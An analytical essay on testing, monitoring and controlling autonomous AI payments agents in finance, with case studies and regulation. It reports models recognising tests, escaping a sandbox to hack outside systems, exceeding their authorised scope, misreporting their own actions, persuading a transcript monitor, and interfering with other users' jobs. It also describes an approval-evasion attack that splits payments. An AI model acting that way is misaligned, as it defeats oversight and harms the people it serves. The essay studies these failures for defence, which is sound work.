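The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" in which results from pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a system will behave in the real world. It also notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The gap would exist even if no model recognised a test, because tests are narrower and tidier than real work.

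### What a clean result is worth

Claude Opus 5.5 delivered no attacks in 300 runs. By the rule of three, this supports an upper bound of 1 per cent on how often it attacks in such scenarios, though this is somewhat generous because the runs were three repeats of the same 100 scenarios. If a model recognised 90 per cent of its tests and always behaved well in those, only the other 30 runs would be evidence of how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the upper bound would rise to 10 per cent. If it recognised every test, the runs would provide no upper bound for that behaviour.

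That is a worst case. A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would in use. However, a clean result looks the same whether the model always behaves well or does so only when it recognises a test, and running more tests of the same kind does not help to tell the two apart.

A failed test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one, because a model has little incentive to behave worse in tests than in use. AISI's findings come from cybersecurity challenges, and Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about how far these findings extend to other work. A payments agent with five tools and no open internet access could not have done what Mythos 5 did, but it could still decide that an inconvenient approval rule does not apply in a given case.

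### Trials on live work and gradual release

One option is to test the agent on real work without letting its decisions take effect. The bank could give the agent each morning's invoices while its old system makes the payments, then compare the agent's decisions with the old system's. The invoices would be current and genuine, without the clues that can show an invoice was invented. Utah's prescription pilot is similar while doctors still approve every renewal, and it has revealed excessive caution that a study of diagnoses could not have shown.

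Trials in which the agent's decisions have no effect work less well for long tasks. If the agent's payment is never sent, the supplier does not reply and the balance does not change, so an agent that checks its work will soon notice. Criminals also have no reason to adapt to the agent during such a trial.

Gradual release lets decisions take effect but limits how many people a fault can harm. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations but planned to open it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Twenty-five days after OpenAI's announcement, AISI published its finding that the model attacked more often than its predecessors. Customers had not seen the results before then, though OpenAI may have.

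IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's conduct before giving it to more of its own staff as an agent. A day is long enough to find a common fault but may be too short to find a rare one. If the payments bank let its agent handle 2,000 payments a day for a month and found no serious failure, it could claim a serious failure rate below one in 20,000. At full volume, that could still mean ten serious failures a day.

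### A release that testing stopped

Because an update interrupts a model's track record, the obvious response is to retest after each one, and this has already kept one model off the market. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which could handle more complex tasks with less human help, in October 2026, but dropped the plan in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than the previous version on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its own actions accurately.

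This is good evidence that tests can still detect bad behaviour in a very capable model, and that a company will sometimes act on the results against its own commercial interest. Evaluation awareness does little to weaken this evidence, since the model failed even if it knew it was being tested. But the model was compared with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale and had itself attacked outsiders in about a third of AISI's scenarios. Requiring each version to be no worse than the last does not show that any of them is good enough. One cancelled release also does not show how many faults the same tests have missed.

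A bank cannot leave testing to its supplier, whose tests probably contain few German invoices. It can keep its own collection of difficult cases, add to it regularly, and test every new version on all of them. It also needs a contract that lets it stay on the old version until it has the results. Otherwise, the supplier could replace the model overnight, and the bank would have to test the new version while it was already paying customers' bills.

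### Monitoring in use and looking inside the model

Monitoring observes real use directly, so it does not depend on a test resembling that use. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team discovered the July incident by noticing unusual data transfers leaving its systems. This was an ordinary alarm about the agents' network activity, and it did not require anyone to interpret their reasoning. But the unauthorised actions had begun about three days earlier, and a comparable alarm at the bank would have to sound within minutes.

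Monitors that read a model's reasoning are more vulnerable to its bad arguments. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the monitor it used to review transcripts afterwards would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model had convincingly explained why its actions were acceptable. Anthropic said the protections in its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour in the AISI incident. That may well be true, but AISI had switched them off, so the incident did not test them.

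A wide enough search of old logs can find what live monitoring missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, although the result depends on one Claude model recognising misconduct by another. The bank could search its own logs in the same way whenever it learns of a new type of fraud.

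Examining a model's internal workings is the most direct way to address evaluation awareness. Anthropic has used this approach to detect suspicions of being tested that Mythos Preview did not write down, and to identify patterns of activity that occur when Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test. When researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in certain tests, which is evidence that awareness had been improving its results. The technique cannot yet rule out that a model recognises tests in other ways, or predict what it will do in a situation nobody has tried.

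Inspecting a model's internals also requires access that a bank renting the model from a supplier does not have, so the bank would have to rely on the supplier's account of what it found.

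## When acceptable decisions add up to harm

Decisions that are each acceptable can together cause harm, so an agent can cause harm even when it behaves in use exactly as it did in its tests. A person who reviews the decisions one at a time has no reason to reject any of them. Tests of a single agent can also miss the harm if the decisions come from several agents or firms.

### Ten small payments

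Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested ways a hijacked agent could get around an approval step. In one scripted attack, the agent tried to move $500 without triggering the approval required for large payments. It sent ten payments of $50 to a recipient the user already dealt with. An aggregate limit, which caps the combined effect of many actions, stopped the attack every time. Without one, the attack always succeeded, whichever approval design was in place.

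These trials used simulated approvers instead of people, so they provide no evidence about human attention. The result also follows almost from logic alone, since no approval screen can stop a payment that nobody has to approve. Still, it shows that the bank cannot fix this weakness by improving the screen.

The limit's default settings require a new approval after five actions or $200 in ten minutes. This stops a rapid burst of payments, but an agent that spreads them out could still send $200 every ten minutes, or $28,800 a day, so a bank also needs daily and monthly limits.

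A clerk who had to approve all ten payments might not do much better, particularly if the payments arrived hours apart among 2,000 others. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, even the clearest prompts did not help with violations spread over several steps.

Kodathala and colleagues found a related gap in Google's sample software for payments by agents. A user can set a budget, but the software compares each payment with the whole budget unless the company that installs it also keeps a running total. Without that total, two payments that each fit the budget can both go through even if together they exceed it. A company could easily believe it had limited total spending when it had only limited each payment, and a test with one large payment would not reveal the mistake.

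For every harm that can build up, someone has to decide what to add up and over what period, and software outside the agent has to keep count and block further actions once the total reaches the limit.

Choosing what to add up is the hard part. The payments agent cannot send more than €10,000 at once, but a deceived agent could send 20 payments of €9,500 to one account, for a total of €190,000. A daily cap of €20,000 per recipient would stop the agent after two payments. If the criminal spread the payments across 20 accounts, no recipient would reach the cap, and the bank would need a second limit on the total it pays to all recently changed accounts.

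Neither limit would catch the agent that overpays by €3 on 2 per cent of payments, because the money goes to thousands of different suppliers. To catch it, the bank has to add up the differences between what suppliers invoiced and what it paid them. An alarm set to sound when the total reaches €1,000 would go off after about two hours. But the invoice amounts must come from somewhere other than the agent, which may have misread them.

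### Four million trades from 212 orders

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost control of a program that sent orders to stock exchanges. While processing 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm eventually lost over $460 million. The program did not use AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened.

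Knight's program split each customer's order into smaller ones. One of its functions, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme due to start on 1 August. The code reused a marker that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened, marked orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it.

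Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. From about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

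Knight also had no procedure for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

Having a person approve each order would not have been a practical safeguard. All 212 customer orders were legitimate, so a careful reviewer would have approved every one. Requiring approval for the smaller orders would have prevented the loss only by bringing the program to a standstill, since 4 million approvals at thirty seconds each take more than 33,000 hours. The smaller orders would not have looked suspicious either. The average trade was for about 100 shares, and nothing in an order that size shows that the customer already has all the shares they asked for. The reviewer could have discovered that only by adding up the earlier trades,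 which was the job of the missing counter.

One approval step could have prevented the whole incident. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. Someone could have done this without time pressure in the days before the market opened. The useful place for per-decision review at Knight was therefore in approving changes to the system.

Automatic limits would have helped most once the fault had started. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it, and no firm-wide limit that could block new orders. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, reaching about $6.65 billion, so a working limit of $2 million would have stopped the program almost immediately.

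Assurance failed at Knight as well. The firm had reviewed its controls, and its chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012. The first review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not cover what would happen if this program malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used leftover test data in live trading, and it responded with fixes for that particular problem. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' risk controls. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

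The payments agent could fail in much the same way. If it lost track of which invoices it had paid, it might pay a €5,000 invoice repeatedly, costing almost €700,000 a minute. Its assurance case should therefore include the claim that total payments against an invoice never exceed the amount due, with the results of attempts to break that rule as evidence.

### Teams in which nobody checks the result

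A bank might split its payments agent's work among several agents. One reads invoices, another maintains account details, and a third sends the money. The third may notice that an account's details changed that morning and pay anyway, because checking them is another agent's job.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of behaviour when comparing single agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so they had to choose how to balance the two.

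The teams' programs missed more patients than the single agents' programs did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams, which meant missing about 16 more of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A bank therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on other work.

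Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix it if they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a psychological term for the way bystanders leave it to each other to help. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between single agents and teams in the sepsis task, although the link was weaker in the news task. Each agent's conduct was defensible in isolation, because developers train agents to stick to the tasks they receive, and an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can also do damage.

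Reviewing each piece of work did not reliably help. In some teams, a reviewer had to approve every part of the program before it counted as finished, and the gap remained even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one agent, the safety lead, was responsible for meeting them and could change any file. Across the five models, teams with both measures caught about 32 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than ordinary teams. A safety lead alone added about 26 points, and the document alone added about 15.

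These experiments used only Claude models, and another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour. The scores also reward caution, since catching more sepsis cases meant spending more money. Even so, the remedy is cheap enough for a bank to try. The bank could make one agent responsible for ensuring that the right supplier receives the right sum, let that agent hold any payment, and name a person who answers for its work.

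### Agents that work for different people

A safety lead is practical when one organisation controls the whole team, but agents also have to share resources with agents that work for somebody else. In four simulated settings of this kind, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving every user with groups in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other.

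In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents completed work worth 30 per cent of the best achievable total, compared with 64 per cent for the coordinator. Many agents in large groups did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents acted at least once in groups of 4, compared with 10 per cent in groups of 16.

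Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often did the opposite, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent four to seven times a run. Runs with this interference usually produced more value overall than runs without it. Judging the group only by its total output would therefore have favoured agents that interfered with other users' jobs. Reviewing each decision separately can miss harm that adds up across decisions, but aggregate measures can also miss harm to individuals.

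In another setting, agents arranged a shared food order or booking. One user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the final order honoured it about twice as often under a coordinator. The request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not yet received it when it placed the order. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs unchanged, 46 per cent succeeded. With software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent did. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference here, although a lead helped considerably with the computing budget.

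In a simulated clinic, clearer instructions alone raised the share of urgent patients whom Opus 5's agents booked in time, without leaving a displaced patient unbooked, from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The coordinator, which did not have the new instructions, reached 84.3 per cent. The right remedy therefore depended on the setting. The scenarios were built to create conflict, so the size of the gaps may differ in ordinary work.

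A company with €100,000 in its account could have a similar problem if separate agents paid its suppliers, its staff and its taxes. Each agent checks the balance, sees €100,000 and sends €40,000. Each decision is reasonable given what the agent saw, but the three payments together overdraw the account by €20,000. The bank can prevent this by setting the money aside as soon as an agent proposes a payment, so that the next agent sees only €60,000.

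### The crash of May 2010

Nobody can appoint a safety lead for a whole market of competing firms. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. A large investor was then using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

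High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, bought some of these contracts and then began to resell them to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report's finding that they traded over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program treated this trading as ordinary volume, so its 9 per cent rule required it to sell about 2,430 more contracts, far more than the traders had absorbed.

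An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices began to recover soon afterwards, even though the selling program was still running.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined records of individual transactions and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. A supervisor who compared each of these firms with its own normal behaviour would have found little to worry about, and the selling program was also following its instructions.

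People still disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the market as a whole. Chilton (2010), one of the regulators' commissioners, said in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". In *The Telltale Trade*, Daly blamed a single badly timed trade. US authorities later prosecuted a London trader whose fake orders, they said, had contributed to the crash. Better control at one firm might well have prevented the crash, since a sensible price limit would have slowed its selling program. But the firm would have needed to test the program in a market where other programs reacted to it.

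### Herding by AI agents

AI trading agents could act more alike than the programs of 2010 did if many firms rent the same few models. Five banks might each run an agent that fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all five agents will practically never fail on the same day. If the failures all come from one fault in a shared model, all five will fail together about once every three years. Each bank's own records would show the same failure rate in both cases.

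Agents can also converge on the same choice when none of them is faulty. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 50 GPT agents chose between roads. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any single agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Two other model families shifted the same way, but less completely. Using agents from different suppliers may therefore reduce herding without eliminating it, especially if all the agents receive the same forecast.

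Testing agents individually can miss this harm. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between options to complete up to eight jobs. Each agent's instructions contained a number. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others they had different ones. The full set of 216 instructions was identical in both conditions. With one model, the agents sent 160 requests to the most popular option when they shared a number and 158 when they did not, so testing them one by one would have shown almost no difference. Yet the groups completed an average of 5.1 jobs with a shared number and 7.25 with different ones.

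Roads and simulated jobs differ greatly from a bond market, where agents would have money at stake and human traders could step in. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told a parliamentary committee in April that the Bank of England and its counterparts abroad were developing simulations to find out when AI trading agents might herd and worsen a market panic. The work could also explore whether firms should include public policy objectives in the goals they give their agents. Breeden reported no results yet. She said the evidence suggested that firms had not adopted advanced AI in ways that endangered the whole financial system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

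Britain also has a scheme for overseeing suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability, but at that point the Treasury had not placed any supplier under it. Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, reports that a minister expected the first decisions before the end of the year. The scheme would help with an outage at a large AI company, but it is less clear that it would help with herding, which can happen while every supplier's service is working normally.

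### Who could see it

No bank can detect herding from its own records. An exchange sees all the orders on its market, but it doesn't normally know which model produced them. A model supplier may see requests from many banks, but not what those banks already own or how much they would have to sell in a panic. Financial supervisors are in the best position to combine this information, because they can require firms to provide it.

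Supervisors would need a record of every order, including cancelled ones, with an accurate time and the account behind it. They would also need to know which model and version placed the order, what news or price data it had received, and when the model's supplier last updated it. The Financial Stability Board already recommends an identifier for each agent. If firms used a common format, supervisors could check whether agents running on the same model sell at the same moment more often than other agents do. Supervisors could also ask firms for copies of their agents and run them together in a simulated market, although firms would be reluctant to hand over trading strategies.

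Such records are more useful for preparing for a crash than for stopping one. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page shows that US regulators released their main findings on 30 September, almost five months after a crash that lasted about half an hour. Stopping a crash requires automatic pauses like the one at the futures exchange. The SEC worked with stock exchanges to introduce similar pauses for individual shares.

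Payments can have the same problem. A criminal who finds a forged invoice that a widely used model fails to detect could send it to 20 banks and have each pay €9,500 into one account. Every bank would stay within its daily limit for a single recipient, and the criminal would collect €190,000. The bank that holds the account could see all 20 payments, but it could spot the pattern only if it added them up.

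## What would justify the change in finance

For decades, finance has let machines make trades, block suspected card fraud and make many consumer credit decisions without a person approving each one. A bank that wants its payments agent to work the same way has precedents to follow, but it still has to show that the controls that made them acceptable also work on an agent.

### Decisions that nobody approves one by one

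In trading, people choose a strategy, set its limits and watch the firm's total position, while a program decides when to buy and sell. A good price may last only milliseconds, so a firm that approved each order by hand would lose the trade to a faster firm.

In the more familiar case of card-fraud blocking, the bank's software scores each purchase for signs of fraud and accepts or declines it within a fraction of a second. Customers tolerate this because a mistaken refusal usually means only an awkward moment and a text message, and because the bank or the shop usually covers the loss when a fraudulent purchase is accepted.

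Lenders have more time, but many still let software approve or refuse applications for credit cards and small loans, and send only borderline cases to a person. The software is typically a model that scores every applicant on the same few dozen facts, so the lender can test it on past loans before using it on new ones.

Agents have spread quickly in finance, though mostly in supporting roles. The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) cites a survey in which 52 per cent of financial-sector respondents were adopting agents, with 29 per cent running pilots and 23 per cent further along. But only 2 per cent of respondents to the Bank of England's survey gave agents a high degree of autonomy. The Financial Stability Board found that banks were making rapid progress with AI in fraud detection and document processing but were more cautious about using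 it for core financial decisions, partly because they find the models hard to explain.

One large bank has gone further with card fraud. 葉 reports that the agents that watch its 80 million daily signals also drive 75 per cent of its fraud-prevention rules. If agents propose rules and a person approves them, each approval covers every purchase the rule affects. This uses a reviewer's time well, but a bad rule can turn away thousands of honest customers, so the reviewer needs to see how the rule would have performed on last month's purchases.

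### Controls on trading programs and lending models

In the United States, the main control on automated trading is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010 and later enforced against Knight Capital. A broker must have automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the exchange if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, duplicates another order, or looks wrong in price or size. The broker must control these checks itself, so customers cannot loosen them. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule, although Knight's certification did not prevent its losses.

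The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, are more specific about what people do. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise each trading algorithm before its first use and before any substantial update. Staff must monitor trading in real time and receive alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm needs a kill switch that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, and a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a staff member turns it back on.

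The throttle would suit the payments agent well. A person would have to restart the agent after every 50,000 payments, or four times a day, and could check the totals before each restart.

Independent validation is the central control on the models behind lending and other banking decisions. SR 11-7, guidance that US regulators issued in 2011, called for each model to be examined by people who did not build it and who had enough expertise and influence to get it changed. These reviewers were to check that the model's theory made sense, monitor its performance in use, and compare its predictions with what later happened. The Bank of England's counterpart, SS1/23, took effect in 2024 and requires banks to make a named senior manager responsible for their whole framework for managing model risk.

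Lenders also test whether a model treats groups differently. Suppose a model approves 60 per cent of applicants from one ethnic group and 45 per cent from another. The second rate is three quarters of the first. Testers often treat a ratio below four fifths as a warning sign, a threshold borrowed from US employment law. The lender then looks for another model that predicts defaults about as well with a smaller gap. US law also entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, which gives them a chance to find errors that averages would not reveal.

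### Where agents do not fit

Pre-trade limits work because a trading program only sends orders, each with a price and a quantity, so a simple check can cover them all. The same kind of check works on an agent's payments, but an agent with more tools can do harm before any payment exists, for example by editing a supplier's account details. The bank therefore has to limit each tool separately.

Validators of a scoring model know what inputs the model will receive, because every applicant fills in the same form. An agent reads invoices and emails that anybody can write, including people who want to deceive it. DIGIT's *12 steps to safer AI adoption in financial services* (2026) describes a case study from the Financial Stability Board's final report, in which a large life insurer tested its agents and found that they could be manipulated into trying to enter systems without permission. One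 agent tried to delete data files. Testing let the insurer find these problems before release, but no validator could list every message that might cause them.

Comparing predictions with outcomes also becomes harder. A credit model predicts whether somebody will repay, and the lender eventually finds out. An agent's work may have no single correct answer, and the vendor may replace the model before enough outcomes are known. For such cases, the Financial Stability Board's draft suggests benchmarking, which means comparing the system's output with that of another system, preferably one that uses different data or methods. The bank could compare the agent's choice of recipients and amounts with the output of its old payment software, but that software wouldn't help it judge whether the agent's email to a supplier was misleading.

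Tests for unequal treatment assume that each person receives one recorded decision. Suppose the payments agent queries 6 per cent of invoices from suppliers with foreign names and 2 per cent of the others, and eventually pays them all. The approval rates are identical, but the suppliers with foreign names wait for their money three times as often. The bank would have to compare queries and delays as well as payments to notice this.

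### What the Financial Stability Board changed

The Financial Stability Board published its draft guidance on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. The draft already described oversight as meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and suggested that staff who had not helped to build an AI system should monitor it. It also recommended studying the overseers. A reviewer who approves everything an agent proposes may be rubber-stamping, and one who constantly overrides it may have found that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

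For agents that move money, the draft's optional controls included approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value, records of everything the agent did, and restrictions on its direct access to payment systems, so that a person would have to make the payment. A bank that fully adopted the last control could not run the payments agent at all. The draft offered it as one option among many and let each firm judge what was proportionate to its risks, but a supervisor could reasonably ask why a bank had chosen not to use it.

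The final guidance is stricter about agents than the draft, which had already mentioned approval for high-risk actions. According to Reuters, it calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. A trigger has to be written down in advance. Software can enforce a rule such as "the agent stops at €10,000 or at any new recipient", and an auditor can check it, whereas "staff review risky payments" leaves a busy clerk to decide which payments are risky. The Board did not set one figure for everyone, which is sensible given how much firms differ, but this leaves banks under commercial pressure to set their triggers too high.

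The Board also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text warns instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Some personnel controls carry over, such as cancelling a departing employee's access and ensuring that nobody both creates a supplier and pays it. But the comparison also encourages managers to treat a good record as evidence of understanding. A clerk who has paid invoices correctly for a year has probably understood that a disputed invoice should wait, whereas an agent told to minimise late payments might have done equally well only because no invoice was disputed. Widening autonomy in stages is attractive partly because it resembles how firms treat a promising new employee, but the comparison works only if the agent's record includes the cases that matter,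 such as disputed invoices.

Reuters reports that the Board said it strengthened its recommendations because of responses to the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks agents bring. Policymakers were also worried by a series of incidents, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Banks had not objected to controls as such. In its response to the draft, JPMorgan Chase listed practices it was adopting for its own agents, including limits on what agents may do, a traceable record of each agent's actions, circuit breakers, clear human accountability, and "escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions". These boundaries are much the same as the triggers in the final guidance. The list does not include approval of every action. It shows that a large bank and the international regulators have arrived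 at similar designs, but it gives no evidence of how well the controls work.

Regulators differ more over low-risk uses. In July, Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favoured a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). This is compatible with stricter oversight of risky uses, provided that somebody classifies them correctly. An agent that pays 100,000 invoices a day is not low-risk, even if each invoice is for only €40.

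### What British supervisors expect

The Mills Review, published in July 2026, describes how a person's role changes across five stages of AI use, which are listed in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator works alongside it, and a consultant decides after the AI makes a recommendation. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared. An observer sets the limits and monitors outcomes while the AI acts. A bank that stops approving the agent's payments moves from approver to observer.

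The review does not assume that every task will reach the last stage. According to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), the degree of autonomy would depend on the risk of the activity, whether the firm can reverse a decision, and the strength of its governance. Firms could automate more of the routine tasks that are easy to reverse and place stronger human controls on high-value actions. Where firms keep human approval, they should decide what the reviewer sees and how to record any challenge. The review also says firms should be able to reconstruct the basis for an AI system's answer. For the payments agent, this means keeping the invoice, the account record and each tool call behind every payment.

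The review is more cautious about the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) own use of AI. According to Slaughter and May, it recommends that the FCA develop its AI only as far as the consultant and approver stages, with human supervisors still responsible for key decisions. A regulator has good reason to be more careful than a bank, because a firm that loses its licence by mistake may fail before it can appeal, and a refund would not repair that harm.

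Freshfields also points to a practical reason for individual approval that has little to do with accuracy. If a regulated firm cannot establish who pays for a loss caused by another company's agent, it will probably ask a person to confirm each step of a transaction, because the confirmation settles who is liable. A contract that allocated the loss might remove this reason for approval, whereas better monitors would not.

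The FCA published its expectations for agents on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks the systems create, and what controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress. The requirement on controls is the most demanding for the payments bank, which would need to show that its limits and kill switch work on the last working day of the month, with payroll runs queued and a supplier's systems down.

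Firms also have to prepare for agents on the other side of a transaction. Albu adds that a bank should work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payments at all. If a customer's agent instructs the bank's agent to pay a supplier, each may treat the other's message as proof that a person has agreed. The FCA had already announced plans in October for a framework for agentic finance. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the framework will cover agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and execution.

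Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that a company whose agent starts to move money or arrange borrowing may need the FCA's authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider. The main point for a bank that rents its agent is that the bank remains responsible.

### Who answers for a payment nobody approved

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, when a firm breaks a rule in a named executive's area, the regulator can act against the executive personally if it shows that they failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. The executive can therefore be held responsible for a payment they didn't approve or even know about, though they aren't required to prevent every failure.

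An IT failure at the British bank TSB shows how this works for decisions that an executive could not have checked one by one. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for days or weeks. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not made sure the bank got enough assurance that its supplier was ready to run the system. The regulator expected him to question what the supplier had told the bank, not to inspect the code himself.

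This is an uncomfortable precedent for banks that rely on an AI supplier's own tests, as most of those in the Bank of England's survey did. It also suggests that an executive would be helped by evidence that the bank ran its own tests, recorded and followed up doubts, and stopped the agent when the agreed conditions were met. In an honest assurance case, the bank predicts some failures. If it predicted seven frauds a year and seven happen, the executive can argue that the bank knowingly accepted a reasonable risk, but if it predicted none, the executive has to explain why the prediction was wrong.

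The law remains unclear on how much assurance is enough. The Mills review did not try to define "reasonable steps" for decisions that an AI system makes, and planned reforms of the regime are not expected to do so. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers. The FCA responded in October with *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) reports that governance and accountability are among the guidance's three subjects, and predicts that supervisors will look more closely at how firms use AI. Executives can compare their own bank with the examples, but following one does not guarantee a defence.

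### A completed assurance case

So far, the assurance case for the payments agent has only one branch, which covers fraud through changed bank details. The table below completes the case. Every figure is invented for illustration, and a real bank would need to use its own measurements.

| Part of the case | What the bank commits to (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Claim | Wrong and fraudulent payments that nobody approved cost no more than €400,000 a year, and the bank bears the cost |
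| Operating limits | The agent pays euro invoices of up to €10,000 to existing suppliers and cannot edit account details; clerks approve larger payments and payments to new suppliers |
| Limits on totals | No invoice receives more than the amount due; a recipient gets at most €20,000 a day unless a clerk has approved more; recently changed accounts get at most €300,000 a day between them |
| Evidence before launch | A comparison with the old system on 2 million payments; 300 forged invoices; attempts to break every limit |
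| Sampling | Each day clerks rework 400 random payments and 50 to recently changed accounts, without seeing the agent's answer |
| Monitor tests | Of 300 faulty payments planted each month, at least 270 stay blocked |
| Reversal | Software stops an affected class of payments within a minute; the first payment to a changed account waits 24 hours; staff request the return of a wrong payment within an hour |
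| Compensation | The customer has a refund by the end of the next business day, including any late fee |
| Restoring approval | Automatic, if a test or limit fails, if three of the 400 sampled payments are wrong, or if the model changes before the tests are repeated |

Under these limits, clerks approve about 2,000 of the 200,000 daily payments. The claim concerns the other 198,000 and allows for three kinds of loss.

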